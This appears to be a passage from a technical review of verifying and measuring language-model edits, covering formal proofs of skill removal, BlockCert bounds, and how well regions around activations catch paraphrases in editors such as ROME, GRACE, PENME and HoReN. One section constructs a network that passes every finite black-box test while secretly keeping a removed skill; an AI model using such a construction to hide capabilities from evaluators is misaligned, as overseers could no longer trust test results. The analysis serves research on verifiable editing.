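Uddin and colleagues apply verification to the effect of an edit. Their networks have a separate output for each skill, and a positive output means that the skill is active. They define three terms:

- **Removal.** Before the edit, the output for skill A is positive everywhere in a chosen box. After the edit, it is zero or negative everywhere in that box.
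- **Preservation.** After the edit, the output for skill B is still positive throughout the box where it should be, and still not positive throughout the box where it shouldn't be.
- **Certified radius.** This is the furthest that all sides of a box can move outwards before the claim fails.

If a claim holds in one box, it holds in every box inside it, so the largest radius at which the claim holds is easy to find by binary search.

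#### Where exact solving stops

For networks built from ReLUs, Uddin and colleagues use Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. Z3 searches the box for a point that violates the claim. If it proves that no such point exists, the claim holds throughout the box. Otherwise it returns a counterexample.

Each ReLU that could be on or off gives the solver two cases, so the number of combinations can double with every unit. Shi and colleagues note that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for a simple ReLU network. Softmax and LayerNorm use exponentials and division, which the solver's linear arithmetic can't express, so Uddin and colleagues replaced both functions with simpler operations in the transformers they solved exactly.

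Their solver's limit of six tokens and eight activation entries applies to a region that contains every token sequence. Letting the embeddings also vary by 0.005 raised the time for that case from 40 to 230 seconds. With 12 entries instead of eight, the solver took 31 seconds without this variation and exceeded the five-minute limit with it.

Exact proofs also leave a small numerical gap, because they apply to a network with perfect arithmetic, while the actual program rounds its results. For the transformers with simplified attention, Uddin and colleagues prove each claim with a margin of 0.000001, which is larger than the rounding error.

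#### Radii for each model

The researchers switched to bound propagation to handle a standard transformer with softmax and LayerNorm. The region had 448 dimensions (64 entries at each of seven positions), about nine times the 48 that the exact solver could handle.

| Network | Method | Dimensions of region | Removal radius | Preservation radius after edit (before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 16 hidden units | exact | 2 | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 (0.0996) |
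| 3 inputs, two hidden layers | exact | 3 | at least 0.5 | 0.0742 (0.0938) |
| Transformer with simplified attention, 8 entries, 2 heads | exact | 48 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 (0.0344) |
| Standard transformer, 64 entries, 4 heads, 2 layers | bound propagation | 448 | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

In the transformer with simplified attention, the edit switches off one attention head and three MLP neurons. Switching off only the attention heads, or only the MLP, leaves skill A active. The edit preserves skill B but cuts its certified radius by almost two-thirds.

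In the standard transformer, Uddin and colleagues couldn't find a set of heads and neurons responsible for skill A alone, so they blocked attention at certain positions instead. An attack first broke the removal claim at a radius of 0.03 and the two preservation claims at 0.05 and 0.1. The true radii lie between those values and the certified ones. On the two-input network, where they could run both methods, bound propagation gave the same radii as the exact solver.

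They also compared switching off components with *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the activations. On the two-input network, switching off the neurons for skill A left skill B's radius at 0.0996. Steering reduced it to 0.0908 at a strength of 4 and to 0.0656 at 16. On the transformer with simplified attention, no steering strength both removed skill A and preserved skill B.

The edited output can still depend on the information behind a removed skill. To check this, Uddin and colleagues compare two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in that information. In one small network with entangled skills, changing that information could move the output for skill A by up to 63 before the edit and by up to 10 afterwards, although the output never became positive.

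All these proofs require a skill with an exact definition, such as detecting whether a sequence contains more « marks than » marks. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that harmful capabilities often have no such definition.

### Why no finite test can replace the proof

Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite, deterministic black-box test can certify that a skill has been removed. For any finite list of test inputs, their proof constructs an edited network that passes every test and still has the skill.

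The first coordinates of the test inputs are a finite set of numbers, so there are gaps between them. Choose c and w so that the interval from c − w to c + w lies inside a gap. Three ReLUs that read only the first coordinate, x, can then form a tent:

β[ReLU(x − c + w) − 2ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)]

This tent is zero outside the interval and rises to βw at its centre. We can build a network whose output for skill A is a normal circuit plus the tent, minus βw/2. If the normal circuit is strong enough to outweigh the βw/2, the unedited network has the skill wherever it should.

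The edit switches off the normal circuit, so the output is just the tent minus βw/2. At every test input the tent is zero, so the output is negative and the skill seems to be gone. But within w/2 of c, the output is positive and the skill survives.

Choosing each test after seeing earlier results doesn't help. Suppose a properly edited network passes the testing procedure. If we add a tall enough tent that avoids every input the procedure tried, the new network gives the same outputs on those inputs. The procedure therefore runs the same tests, and the new network passes too.

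In the example with 40,401 tests, the inputs form a 201 by 201 grid with neighbouring points 0.002 apart. The tent is 0.6 high and fits between two columns of the grid. The solver proved that the edit preserved skill B, so the edit would have passed even a partly formal check.

The example relies on a steep function, whose output rises by 0.6 over a distance of 0.0006, a slope of 1,000. If a tester knew that the slope could never exceed 1,000, a grid with points less than 0.0006 apart would prove that the output stays below zero, because it is −0.3 at each point and couldn't reach zero between them. But a bound on the slope has to come from the weights, which a black-box tester can't see. Grids also become impossible in high dimensions. With 201 values for each coordinate, the 448-dimensional region would need about 10^1032 points.

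The theorem doesn't cover random tests, which can give a statistical limit on how much of the region still has the skill. But they can easily miss a small part of the region where the skill remains. If that part is 1.5 millionths of the region, 1,000 random inputs have about a 99.85% chance of missing it.

### Starting the proof deeper in the model

Uddin and colleagues place their regions at the embeddings, before the first layer, so their proofs have to cover the whole model. Bound propagation could also start from a joint region at the edited layer. It would then pass through fewer layers, and the limits would usually be tighter.

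But a proof that starts at a middle layer doesn't establish which prompts it covers. At the embedding layer, each token's vector comes from a known, finite list, which is how Uddin and colleagues can build a region that contains every six-token sequence. There is no such list at a middle layer, where the activations depend on everything the earlier layers have computed.

Token positions also become harder to treat separately in deeper layers. Any token can follow any other in the input text, so varying each position independently always gives a possible input. By the middle of the model, attention has mixed information between positions, so most combinations of independently chosen activations correspond to no prompt.

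The radii at different layers aren't comparable either, because activations differ in size from layer to layer. A radius of 0.0091 at the embeddings may be a much larger or smaller relative change than the same radius at a middle layer.

### BlockCert: measured changes on traced prompts

Andric's BlockCert can handle much larger models because it doesn't try to guarantee an edit over a whole region of activations. It runs a chosen set of prompts through a model, records the activations and measures how much a replacement block's output differs from the original's. It stores the results in a certificate that anyone can check by rerunning the same prompts. The certificate does not cover other prompts.

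Andric also proves a theorem about replacing several blocks, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. If replacing block i changes its output by at most εᵢ for every possible input, and block j has Lipschitz constant Lⱼ both before and after replacement, the final change is at most

Σᵢ εᵢ ∏_{j>i} Lⱼ

Each local change is multiplied by the constants of all the blocks after it. The theorem requires a value of εᵢ that holds for every input, but Andric measured it for TinyLlama on ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. The resulting bound is therefore conditional on the measured values holding for all other inputs.

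Such bounds can be far larger than the measured changes, as an editing experiment shows. Andric reduced the output of the MLP in block 15 of TinyLlama to a third of its usual size. On the traced prompts, this changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final activation by up to 42.23, about ten times as much. If each of the six blocks after the edited one had a constant of 160,000, the smallest in Andric's table, the product of their constants would allow the change to grow by a factor of about 10^31.

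The size of the change also doesn't determine what the model will do. After the edit, TinyLlama refused three of 12 harmful requests instead of none, according to a keyword check, and still answered all 12 harmless ones. No one could have predicted these results from the figure of 42.23. Uddin and colleagues point out that a small change in the output can damage one skill even though another survives a large change.

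A bound on the change could keep existing answers the same if it held for every prompt of interest. When the final activation moves by at most D, the gap between two tokens' scores changes by at most D times the length of the difference between their output weight vectors. An answer token would stay the same if its score exceeded every other token's by more than the bound for that pair.

### The size of model that verifiers can handle

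| Work | Largest model taken through to its output | What varies | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues | 2 layers, 64 entries | all positions | proof |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 layers, 512 entries | one word | proof, with simplified normalisation |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small: 12 layers, 768 entries | all positions | certificate with a sampled error term |
| Andric | TinyLlama: 22 layers, 1.1 billion parameters | nothing beyond the traced prompts | measurement |

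Researchers often test editing methods on models with 8 billion parameters, about 65 times as many as GPT-2 small has. The leading commercial models of 2026 are probably even larger.

Prompt length adds to the gap, because the regions in these experiments typically cover fewer than ten tokens, while people give deployed models whole documents. The computation needed also rises quickly with model size. Zhang and colleagues needed about 45 minutes per prompt to check attention in only the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They certified 41% of cases, although their attack failed on 91%.

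None of the four proves anything about a deployed language model's answer over a joint region at a middle layer, which guaranteeing an edit like ROME's would require.

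## Which real prompts fall inside the region?

Even a proof that extends from the edited layer to the answer applies to a prompt only if the earlier layers map that prompt into the region. Researchers check this by running prompts through the model and recording the activations. Most of these experiments were designed to evaluate editing methods, not region guarantees, so their results need some reinterpretation as measures of coverage and false hits.

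### Rewording the subject

Yan and colleagues measured how far a subject's key moves when the text changes. They took 100 facts from CounterFact and recorded keys in layer 5 of LLaMA-2 7B. For each subject, they had GPT-4o mini write ten other names for the same thing, as "Republic of Slovenia" is for "Slovenia". They also shuffled each subject's tokens into ten random orders. In a third test, they put 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before the prompt.

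They divided each key's whitened similarity to the original key by the original key's similarity to itself, so an unchanged key scores 1. This score is roughly the share of ROME's edit that the key would receive. Rephrasing and shuffling generally lowered the score to less than 0.4, and sometimes to the level of randomly chosen keys. With the long context, the score ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

These numbers limit what a region guarantee can cover. If every key in a region is proven to receive at least half of the edit, a key that receives a share of 0.4 must be outside that region, whatever the region's shape. The region would therefore exclude most of the rephrased subjects, and some of the original subjects when they follow a long text.

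ROME still produces the new answer for many of these prompts. The table shows how often it was the model's top choice.

| Model and dataset | Edited prompt | Rephrased subject | Shuffled subject | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, CounterFact | 100.0% | 61.0% | 13.0% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B, CounterFact | 99.9% | 71.1% | 14.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2-7B, CounterFact | 99.6% | 63.2% | 20.0% | 94.1% |
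| LLaMA-2 7B, zsRE | 92.1% | 44.4% | 4.7% | 68.2% |
| Mistral-7B, zsRE | 97.2% | 49.2% | 4.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, zsRE | 98.3% | 53.8% | 11.0% | 76.8% |

On LLaMA-2 7B, the edit works for 61.0% of the rephrased CounterFact subjects, although no guarantee covers those prompts and their keys generally receive less than 0.4 of the edit. A small share can be enough because ROME's new values are such long vectors.

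Yan and colleagues shuffled subjects only to see how token order affects the key. A shuffled string such as "ia Sloven" doesn't name a country, so the low scores for these strings don't count against the edit.

MEMIT scored 73.3% on the rephrased CounterFact subjects in LLaMA-2 7B, higher than ROME. But it left only 91.2% of related facts unchanged, compared with 96.1% for ROME.

### How many rewordings a ball catches

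Coverage matters more for a gated edit than for a weight edit, because a prompt outside the region keeps its old answer. Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to edit T5-small, a 60-million-parameter question-answering model, on a sequence of 1,000 zsRE questions, and counted how many held-out rewordings fell inside GRACE's balls. With a starting radius of 0.1, 60% of the held-out questions eventually fell inside a ball, and the codebook had grown to 547 entries. Larger starting radii gave smaller codebooks whose balls each contained more questions.

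The 60% is the combined coverage of hundreds of balls, many of which came from other rewordings of the same questions. Questions that landed in a ball usually got the answer that zsRE counts as correct, though that answer can be wrong. In one of the listed successes, a single codebook entry gives the architect's name for both "Who was Queen Victoria Building designed by?" and "Who was the Queen Victoria Building designed for?" The second question asks for the client, but zsRE lists it as a rewording of the first.

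Coverage of paraphrases is much lower when it depends only on the ball around one prompt. In the next table, the CounterFact results come from Rizwan and colleagues, and the zsRE results come from Fang and colleagues' 2026 experiments comparing GRACE with HoReN.

| Model | Dataset | GRACE edits | Edited prompts correct | Paraphrases correct | Other prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | CounterFact | 2,000 | 100% | 14.0% | 86.0% |
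| GPT2-XL | CounterFact | 2,000 | 100% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | CounterFact | 2,000 | 100% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | zsRE | 1,000 | 99% | 2% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | zsRE | 1,000 | 99% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | zsRE | 1,000 | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | zsRE | 2,000 | 61% | 1% | 100% |
| SEA-LION 32B | zsRE | 1,000 | 43% | 2% | 100% |

Except in T5-small, the balls leave out almost all the prompts they should exclude, but they also leave out almost all the paraphrases they should include. The zsRE figures may even overstate coverage, because Fang and colleagues score the share of answer tokens that are correct, and an unedited model gets some tokens right by chance.

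These scores depend on the settings. Fang and colleagues used a starting radius of 1 for every model, although activation sizes differ between models. They also placed the codebook in a late layer, such as layer 29 in the Llama models. Hartvigsen and colleagues had already found that small balls in a late layer of T5 covered no new paraphrases, while balls in the middle layers covered some. The newer results show that GRACE covers almost no paraphrases with its standard settings, but another radius or layer might cover more.

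### Unrelated text with a similar key

Yan and colleagues looked for false hits by searching about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys similar to those of CounterFact subjects. They filtered out text that mentioned the subject and kept the ten closest keys for each subject. For "Michael Jordan", the closest key came from a passage about career assists that ends in "Kobe", the first name of another basketball player. For the BMW Z3, a sports car, the closest key came from a passage about a race that ends in "Toyota Celica". For Emmitt Smith, an American football player, it came from a list of baseball pitchers.

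The reported similarities are raw numbers, such as 3,899 for the Kobe passage and 8,470 for the list of pitchers. Dividing them by the subject key's whitened similarity with itself, kᵀC⁻¹k, converts them into shares of the edit. If C is the average of kkᵀ over the sampled keys, the average self-similarity of those keys is exactly the number of entries in a key, which is 11,008 for LLaMA-2 7B. For a subject with that average self-similarity, the Kobe passage would receive roughly 35% of the edit and the list of pitchers roughly 77%.

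A particular subject can be far from the average, so the true shares may differ a lot. But if they are this size, some unrelated passages receive as much of an edit as a rephrased subject does, so no threshold on the share could separate the two groups.

The search picks out the ten most extreme keys among 80 million, so it shows that close matches exist but doesn't measure how common they are. ROME scores 96.1% on related facts, which suggests that most neighbouring prompts receive too little of the edit to change their answers.

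### Prompts that share words

Rizwan and colleagues tested a more ordinary source of false hits. They took 500 edits from CounterFact and matched each with one paraphrase and one prompt that shares many of its words but is about something else. For the edit "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the paraphrase would be "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" and the other prompt would be "The twin city of Portsmouth is". They then checked which of the two had an activation closer to the edit's.

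In a version of this test at layer 2, the wrong prompt was closer in 46% of cases for T5-small, 10% for GPT2-XL and 11% for Llama-2-7B. Random activations would give 50%, so T5-small hardly did better than chance. Whenever the wrong prompt is closer, any ball centred on the edit's activation that contains the paraphrase also contains the wrong prompt.

Layer 2 is a favourable place to measure the rate. In most of the models, the rate was lower in the early layers after the first, rose again in the middle layers and fell slightly towards the end. Rizwan and colleagues chose layer 2 for their editor because shared words mattered least there.

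CounterFact is also a demanding test. Of all the distinct tokens that appear in an edit or its neighbouring prompt, 43% appear in both, compared with only 40% for an edit and its paraphrase. In zsRE, the unrelated questions come from a different dataset and the overlap is 9%, so an editor can get a high score for leaving them alone without being able to distinguish similar prompts about different subjects.

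The rates may not apply exactly to GRACE's keys. Rizwan and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens, or used a special sentence token where the model has one, while GRACE uses the last token in models that generate text. They also compared only one paraphrase with one wrong prompt for each edit. A real edit has many of both, so it is more likely that some wrong prompt is closer to the edited prompt than some paraphrase is.

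### Prompts about the same subject

If the key comes from the subject's last token, prompts that differ only after the subject share a key, so some false hits are unavoidable. Any region that covers "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" also covers "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied nine weight editors to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, making 2,000 edits per dataset, and then added a negation to each prompt. With AlphaEdit on a version of CounterFact, the model gave the new answer to 95.6% of the original prompts and 73.1% of the negated ones. For example, after an edit that changed Darrieux's language from French to English, the model would also complete a prompt ending in "is not" with "English".

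Across the nine editors, the rate for negated prompts was between 67% and 77% on this dataset and between 83% and 89% on zsRE. On a third dataset, WikiCounterfact, it was only 4% to 8%, although the editors succeeded on 65% to 78% of the original prompts. Later layers can evidently sometimes account for the negation, even though they receive the same edited vector at the subject.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits link the subject to the new answer without using the meaning of the rest of the sentence. This conclusion fits the mechanism, but the test probably exaggerates the effect, because "not English" was a true completion for Darrieux before the edit and an unedited model might sometimes give it too.

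A key taken from the last token of the prompt would differ between "is" and "is not", but it would also vary more with the wording of the question.

### What else an activation encodes

These results arise because an activation encodes wording, position and context as well as meaning, since predicting the next token depends on all of them. Shuffling a subject's tokens changes only their order, including which token comes last, so the change in the subject's key must come from that order. Adding a long text leaves the subject intact, so the change in its key must come from the context.

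A simple example shows why this is a problem for balls. Suppose the first entry of an activation reflects meaning and the second reflects wording. The Pittsburgh edit has the activation (0, 0). The Portsmouth prompt differs from it only in meaning and is at (2, 0). The paraphrase differs from it only in wording and is at (0, 3). A ball centered on the edit needs a radius of at least 3 to contain the paraphrase, so it also contains the Portsmouth prompt.

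Real activations mix meaning and wording in the same entries, and the mixture changes from layer to layer. Rizwan and colleagues hypothesize that information about each token stays mostly at that token's position in the early layers, and that attention then combines it across positions. This would explain why shared words matter more in the middle layers.

Activations also vary in length. Fang and colleagues compared two ways of matching prompts to keys in LLaMA-3.1-8B after 1,000 zsRE edits. GRACE's ordinary distance gave a paraphrase score of 7%. Scaling all activations to the same length and comparing only their directions raised the score to 33%, while at least 99% of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. They conclude that an activation's length mostly reflects how the prompt is phrased, while its direction indicates which fact the prompt is about.

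The comparison also changed the size of the region. The direction test accepted any activation within about 32 degrees of a key, while a ball of radius 1 around a key of length 10 reaches only about 6 degrees from the key, and less if the key is longer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the wider region rather than from ignoring length. Two-thirds of the paraphrase score was still missing, so directions vary with wording too.

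### Would a larger ball solve the problem?

Making the balls larger might raise GRACE's low paraphrase scores, and the measurements partly support this. In Llama-2-7B, the paraphrase was closer than the wrong prompt to the ball's center in 89% of the comparisons, so for each of those pairs some radius would include the paraphrase and exclude the wrong prompt.

The right radius differs from edit to edit. Suppose one edit has a paraphrase at a distance of 4 and the nearest prompt it should exclude at 6, while another has a paraphrase at 9 and the nearest prompt it should exclude at 11. The first edit needs a radius between 4 and 6 and the second needs one between 9 and 11, so no single radius works for both. GRACE gives every new entry the same starting radius, and setting better ones requires examples of the prompts that each ball should include and exclude.

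Hartvigsen and colleagues tested different starting radii by making thousands of zsRE edits to T5-small. With larger radii, the model answered unseen rewordings better but did worse on questions from its original dataset and on questions that earlier edits had corrected. Results stopped changing above a radius of about 6, perhaps because the balls then covered nearly every question.

The scores that Rizwan and colleagues report for GRACE and MELO, which uses the same kind of balls, include both extremes:

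| Editor and model | Dataset | Paraphrases correct | Other prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELO, GPT2-XL | CounterFact | 2.0% | 100% |
| GRACE, GPT2-XL | zsRE | 1.0% | 100% |
| GRACE, T5-small | zsRE | 99.3% | 73.0% |
| MELO, GPT2-XL | zsRE | 100% | 0.4% |

In the last row, the edits reached every paraphrase but also changed the answers to almost all unrelated questions. The rows differ in model and dataset as well as ball radius, so they don't isolate the effect of the radius. They do show that a perfect score on paraphrases means little without the score on unrelated questions.

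A larger region works best when prompts outside the edit's scope are far away. On zsRE, comparing directions matched many more paraphrases with hardly any false matches. WikiBigEdit, a harder dataset, tests each edit with questions about related facts on the same subject. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, HoReN, which also matches by direction, left 99% of answers outside the edits' scope unchanged on zsRE but only 65% on WikiBigEdit.

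### Newer models, chat prompts and other languages

Many of these measurements come from small and old models. GPT2-XL dates from 2019 and LLaMA-2 from 2023, and T5-small has fewer parameters than the original BERT. In 2026, Fang and colleagues extended the paraphrase results to models with up to 32 billion parameters. On zsRE, GRACE's paraphrase score stayed between 1% and 6% in every model they tested with at least 7 billion parameters, and these models came from several developers. On WikiBigEdit, it was 7% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Size alone evidently doesn't bring paraphrases into GRACE's balls, at least up to 32 billion parameters.

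Most of the test prompts are short English questions or unfinished sentences, but people usually give a chat model instructions, often after a long conversation. Liu and colleagues came closer to this in one experiment by asking an edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. AlphaEdit had succeeded on 86.0% of the original CounterFact prompts, but the model it edited judged only 31.2% of the statements correctly. With the other eight editors, the model judged between 27% and 37% correctly.

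These failures may have occurred because the keys had moved. The subject's key may also have received most of the edit, but the later layers failed to turn a change that favours "English" into the answer "true". Measuring the keys would distinguish the two explanations.

Text from earlier in a chat could also affect keys, because it comes before the subject. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, 512 tokens of unrelated text before the subject lowered some similarities to 0.2. Chat software also usually adds the same marker to the end of every user message, so an editor that takes its key from the last token of the prompt would compare activations at identical tokens. This could bring unrelated prompts closer together.

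A prompt in another language may use different tokens for the subject, such as "Slovenija" instead of "Slovenia". If rephrasing a prompt in English can reduce a key's share of the edit to below 0.4, translating it could plausibly reduce the share at least as much. But the English results don't show whether it does, because a model may represent a translated name more like the original name than it does an unusual English name.

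## Can the region be drawn better?

The lowest coverage figures come from balls of fixed radius around one key, using the ordinary distance between activations. An editor can change the region's shape, the layer, or the way distance is measured. Each change can help the region cover more of the right prompts, but some make the guarantee harder to prove.

### Boxes around reworded sentences

Casadio and colleagues drew regions around many versions of a sentence instead of a single version. Their classifier is meant to recognise either questions about whether the speaker is a robot or requests for medical advice. A separate model, called a sentence encoder, first processes the text and gives similar sentences similar vectors. The classifier then reads a vector with 30 entries.

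To build a region, the researchers generated variants of a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" Simple rules added spelling mistakes or deleted, repeated and reordered words, and a language model called Polyjuice rewrote whole medical queries. The researchers encoded the variants as vectors and noted the lowest and highest value of each entry, which gives the smallest box around all the vectors. They also rotated the coordinates to follow the directions in which the vectors vary most, which makes the boxes tighter.

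They define three measures:

- *Verifiability* is the share of boxes for which a verifier proves that the classifier gives the right class at every point.
- *Generalisability* is the share of unseen sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one box, so it measures coverage.
- *Embedding error* is the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class. It is related to false hits, but a box with one such sentence counts the same as a box with a hundred.

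The table compares these boxes with cubes around single sentences, for a classifier with ordinary training and a verifier called ERAN.

| Dataset | Region | Unseen sentences inside | Regions verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | cubes extending 0.005 each way | 1.95% | 88.67% |
| Robot questions | cubes extending 0.05 each way | 38.47% | 0.00% |
| Robot questions | boxes around word-level variants | 47.67% | 1.80% |
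| Robot questions | one box for all the questions | 50.91% | 0.00% |
| Medical queries | cubes extending 0.005 each way | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Medical queries | cubes extending 0.05 each way | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Medical queries | boxes around Polyjuice rewrites | 28.74% | 50.09% |
| Medical queries | one box for all the queries | 37.13% | 0.00% |

For the robot questions, the boxes around variants had about the same average volume as the larger cubes but contained more unseen sentences, so their shape helped. For the medical queries, the boxes were about 200 times as large as those cubes and contained almost the same share of sentences, although far more of the boxes passed verification. The single large box had the highest coverage on both datasets, but the verifier could not prove it even after further training.

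Using a more precise verifier, Marabou, and training on the worst point in each box raised the verified share to 45.12% for the robot questions and 82.24% for the medical queries. Adding the variants to the training data without searching for worst points lowered the share from 11.69% to 11.30% for the robot questions and from 61.57% to 38.22% for the medical queries. Provable repair could impose the box condition directly when it chooses new weights.

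The coverage figures of 47.67% and 28.74% count all the boxes, verified or not, so coverage by verified boxes could be much lower. The unseen sentences were also variants of the sentences the boxes came from, with the same kinds of typing errors and word changes, so a question that someone phrases from scratch might fall inside a box less often.

Automatic rewording can also put the wrong sentences into a region. Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check rewordings by Vicuna, a chat model. One judged that 20% of the reworded robot questions no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24% didn't, though they often disagreed about which ones. One medical query, "Where did my period go??", became a question about a misplaced object. A filter removed rewordings whose vectors were too far from the original's, and with the smallest encoder it discarded a third of the reworded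 robot questions. But this filter relies on the same encoder whose mistakes it should catch.

### Shapes at the edited layer

Boxes of this kind may do worse at an edited layer, where activations are used to predict the next token rather than to compare sentences and have many more entries. Suppose the entries vary independently and an editor draws a box around ten paraphrases. An eleventh paraphrase falls within the range of any one entry with probability 9/11. It falls inside the whole box with probability (9/11)³⁰, or 0.2%, if there are 30 entries, and about 10⁻⁶⁷ if there are 768. With 768 entries, the editor would need about 2,200 paraphrases to reach 50% coverage. Real entries are correlated, so the editor would need fewer, and could also widen the box.

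A *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains all the given points, fits the points more tightly than a box does. Casadio and colleagues rejected hulls because computing one takes on the order of p^(m/2) steps for p points in m dimensions. If the later layers are linear, however, a proof can check the margin at only the paraphrases, without computing the hull, as with the vertices of a polytope.

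The hull of ten points has at most nine dimensions, so in a space with 768 dimensions almost every new activation will miss it. Ball repair fixes this at no extra cost. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the paraphrases' activations, and suppose the edited matrix W satisfies the ball condition around each one:

aᵀWvⱼ + b − r‖Wᵀa‖ ≥ γ for every j

The margin is then at least γ at every point within distance r of the hull, because any such point is a weighted average of the vⱼ plus a displacement no longer than r. The guarantee therefore also covers the space between the balls.

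A cosine cap contains the activations whose direction lies within an angle φ of the key's. Suppose all activations have length R after normalisation, and let ψ be the angle between the key and the vector Wᵀa. If ψ + φ is at most 180°, the lowest margin in the cap is

R‖Wᵀa‖cos(ψ + φ) + b

With b = 0, the margin is positive throughout the cap only if ψ + φ is less than 90°. HoReN, which matches prompts by direction, uses caps of 32° to 37° for Llama models and 53° to 57° for Qwen and SEA-LION. A weight edit could hold over a 57° cap only if Wᵀa were within 33° of the key. Two random directions in a space with this many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the edit would have to create that alignment.

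### Which layer to edit

Editing at a later layer leaves less computation for the proof to cover, but the right prompts may be easier to recognise at an earlier one. WARP edits next to the output, while Sutton and colleagues place their detector neurons about halfway through the model. PENME, the editor by Rizwan and colleagues, works at layer 2, where shared words mattered least. In Llama-2-7B, that would leave 30 of the 32 layers for a proof to cover.

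A proof about a weight edit at layer 2 would have to cover nearly the whole model. PENME avoids this by storing each answer as text and returning that text when a prompt matches, without running the later layers. The answer is therefore certain for every activation in the region, whatever the region's shape. But the stored text can't adapt to the rest of the prompt. For longer answers, Rizwan and colleagues instead put the stored fact into a new prompt and let the model write the reply, so the output is uncertain again.

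The type of layer may matter as well as its depth. HoReN normally reads activations inside an MLP block, where ROME's keys are. Fang and colleagues instead attached it to an attention layer in GPT-OSS-20B, which splits each MLP layer into many alternative blocks. HoReN's paraphrase score was 66% to 69% in that model and at least 89% in three others after the same numbers of edits. They attribute the difference to the layer type, but they tested only one such model, so something else about it could be responsible.

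These results don't show which layer is best for a guarantee. WARP's experiments give certified radii at a single layer. Rizwan and colleagues compare depths, but they measure how well prompts separate, not how much a verifier could prove.

### REP: moving keys towards the edit

An editor can also leave the region's shape alone and move the activations before comparing them. Yan and colleagues do this with an adapter called REP, which changes a key k to

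k̂ = gate(k) · proj(k) + k

The projection computes a correction, and the gate controls whether it is applied to each token. When the gate is closed, the key stays the same.

They train the adapter on keys from rephrased subjects in different contexts. For each such key, the first part of the loss is

−|(k̂/‖k̂‖)ᵀC⁻¹k\*|

which falls as the whitened similarity to the edit's key k\* grows. Dividing by the length of k̂ stops the adapter from reducing the loss simply by making keys longer. The second part penalises any change to k\* itself.

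A low loss doesn't guarantee that a key receives a large share of the edit, because the share also depends on the key's length, which isn't included in the first part of the loss. The absolute value also means that a strongly negative similarity lowers the loss as much as a strongly positive one, although a key with negative similarity would receive the edit in reverse. The sign problem may not matter in practice if most keys start with a positive similarity.

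With ROME on LLaMA-2 7B, REP raised success on rephrased subjects from 61.0% to 88.0% for rephrasings used to train the adapter, and from 62.6% to 75.5% for new ones. Less than half of the gain carried over to new rephrasings. The share of related facts left unchanged fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. Yan and colleagues tested one edit at a time, so these results don't show how adapters for many edits would interact.

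REP helped much less with paraphrases of the whole prompt, where success rose from 63.8% to 66.9%. Many of the failures on these paraphrases may arise after the edited layer, where changing the subject's key can't help.

### PENME: learning a new distance

PENME compares activations only after passing them through a small trained network g with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Its loss treats two kinds of pair differently. If D is the distance between an edit and another prompt after the projection, a paraphrase adds ½D² to the loss, which pulls the two together. A prompt that should not receive the edit adds

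½ max(0, m − D)²

which pushes it away until it is at least m from the edit. Other edits in the codebook are pushed away in the same manner if they are similar enough to cause confusion.

Each edit also gets its own threshold, equal to the distance of its furthest training paraphrase plus a small allowance τ. The allowance is necessary because unseen paraphrases tend to lie further from the edit than training ones. Increasing τ improves coverage but causes more false hits, because unseen prompts that should be excluded tend to lie closer to the edit than those in the training set.

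Rizwan and colleagues trained the projection on 1,000 CounterFact examples and tested it on 500 others. The share of cases in which the wrong prompt was closer than the paraphrase fell from 46% to 6.4% for T5-small, from 10% to 2.8% for GPT2-XL, and from 11% to 0% for Llama-2-7B.

The next table shows the results of making 2,000 CounterFact edits or 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B. The last row uses a projection that was trained on 2,000 other CounterFact examples and then kept fixed.

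| Projection | CounterFact paraphrases correct | CounterFact other prompts unchanged | zsRE paraphrases correct | zsRE other prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the edits | 90.6% | 86.9% | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| Trained on other CounterFact examples | 81.8% | 87.1% | 79.2% | 71.6% |

GRACE answered only 0.2% of the CounterFact paraphrases correctly on the same model, so the learned distance greatly increases coverage. But it also changed the answers to 13% of the prompts that should have kept their old ones, compared with 0.3% for GRACE. This is compatible with the perfect separation in the earlier test, because that test compared each edit with only one paraphrase and one wrong prompt. With 2,000 edits, a wrong prompt can fall inside any of 2,000 regions, some of which have large thresholds.

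The last row also shows how much the projection depends on its training data. On new CounterFact edits, it lost some coverage but did not cause more false hits. On zsRE, a different dataset, it changed the answers to 28% of the prompts it should have left alone.

### HoReN: nudging the query

HoReN's comparison of directions found only a third of the paraphrases in the test on LLaMA-3.1-8B. An extra step before the comparison raised the paraphrase score from 33% to 93%, while at least 99% of unrelated answers stayed the same. The step works as follows, where q is the new prompt's activation scaled to length 1:

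1. Give each stored key k a weight proportional to e^(20q·k), so that the most similar keys count most.
2. Average the keys with these weights and scale the result to length 1, which gives a vector n.
3. Replace q with 0.9q + 0.1n, scaled to length 1.

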